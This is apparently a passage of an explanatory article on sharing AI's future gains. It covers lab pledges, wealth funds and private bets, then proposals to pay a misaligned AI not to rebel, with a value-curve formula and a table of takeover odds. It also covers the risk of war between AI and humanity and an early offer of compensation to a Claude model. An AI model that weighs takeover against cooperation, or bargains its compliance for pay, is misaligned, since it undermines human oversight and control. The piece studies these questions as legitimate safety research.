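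In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This removes some of the pressure to race, but OpenAI decides which projects qualify, and the charter doesn't entitle the loser to a share of the winner's gains.

The main pledges at Anthropic are personal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth. They can choose the recipients, and their promise doesn't bind the company's other shareholders.

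Companies have also asked governments to share the gains from AI. In April 2026, OpenAI published ideas for industrial policy that included a public wealth fund to invest in AI companies. Abduramanov objects that the fund would channel public money back to the same few firms. A fund that owned a large stake in every leading company would insure its own country's citizens against any one company winning, but it would not help citizens of countries without such a fund.

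### Deals between individuals

Private individuals could also bargain over the future, and Forethought thinks courts might help them if governments auctioned resources in space. People once treated auctioning radio frequencies as a joke, but the first such auction in the United States raised more than $600 million, and later ones have raised tens of billions. If governments auctioned stars too, two people could put money into escrow today, and the winner could use it to bid. If governments gave stars away instead, the two would face the legal obstacles to promising future income.

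Some of these deals would depend on the answers to philosophical questions. Suppose Ava wants to do good only if there are objective facts about what is good, while Ben wants to do good either way. They could agree that Ben will pay Ava if an AI they both trust concludes that such facts exist, and that she will pay him if it concludes that they don't. Each would then have more money in the situation where it mattered more to them. They would have to choose the model and the wording of the question in advance, and each might try to pick a model likely to give the answer they wanted.

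### Paying an AI not to rebel

A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could also compete for control of the future. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and MacAskill imagine one that wants to make paperclips and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe. If it openly makes paperclips instead of doing its job, people will modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. People could give it something to lose by paying it for its work. But if it valued every unit of resources equally, it would want more than half of the universe as payment.

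Thornley and MacAskill therefore suggest training AIs to have sharply diminishing returns to resources, whatever else they want. Their example AI values w dollars at

1 − e^(−0.01w)

which can never exceed 1 and has already reached 0.98 at $394. An even chance of ruling the universe is worth 0.5 to this AI. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their word, an offer of $394 is enough to make it cooperate. As a continuing wage, that is about ten cents a day.

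More generally, if p is the chance that a rebellion would succeed and q is the chance that people would pay, the AI cooperates when offered more than 100 × ln(q / (q − p)) dollars. The next table compares this AI with one that has the logarithmic curve from the 10,000-unit race and one that has linear value.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Example AI | Logarithm | Linear |
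|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 83% of everything | 98% of everything |
| 50% | 90% | $81 | 2% | 56% |
| 90% | 99% | $240 | 43% | 91% |
| 90% | 80% | No deal | No deal | No deal |

The tiny wage depends on a value curve that flattens at a few hundred dollars. Ordinary caution isn't enough, since an AI with the logarithmic curve might still want most of the universe if it doubted that people would pay. But even an AI whose returns diminished 10,000 times more slowly than the example AI's would settle for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could be a bargain for a superintelligence's work.

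An AI can also be so cautious that it steals $10 it is almost sure of getting away with, and loses the chance of larger wages. Developers can't yet give an AI precise preferences, but Thornley and MacAskill think a rough tendency to prefer likely wages to a risky takeover would be enough.

An AI would not accept any wage if it thought a rebellion was more likely to succeed than people were to pay what they promised. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the most powerful AIs may be in this position. They hope to make deals with weaker AIs first, paying them to admit that they are misaligned or to help make their successors safe.

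Goldstein's paper on war between AI and humanity gives reasons to expect such bargains to fail. People find it hard to measure an AI's abilities or understand its reasoning, so the two sides may disagree about who would win a war. A deal that suited a weak AI might not suit a stronger one from the next training run. Human enemies often limit their conflicts by respecting an obvious line, such as a river or a border, but people and AIs may have no such line. Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they improve.

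The AI would also need a reason to trust people, who could refuse to pay once it had done the work. A small wage helps, because the AI would know that people could easily afford it, and people could build a record of paying. The article *AI rights for human safety* argues that existing legal institutions are not ready for conflicts between people and misaligned AIs. An AI can't currently own its wages or sue an employer who keeps them.

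Researchers have tried this on a very small scale. In early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who later co-wrote Plan A, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic offered a Claude model a way to object to its training and money to spend on causes it chose. They then made the donations. Keeping a few promises is a start, but developers control almost everything an AI sees during training, so an AI that reads about people keeping their word to other AIs may reasonably wonder whether its developers wrote the story to test it.
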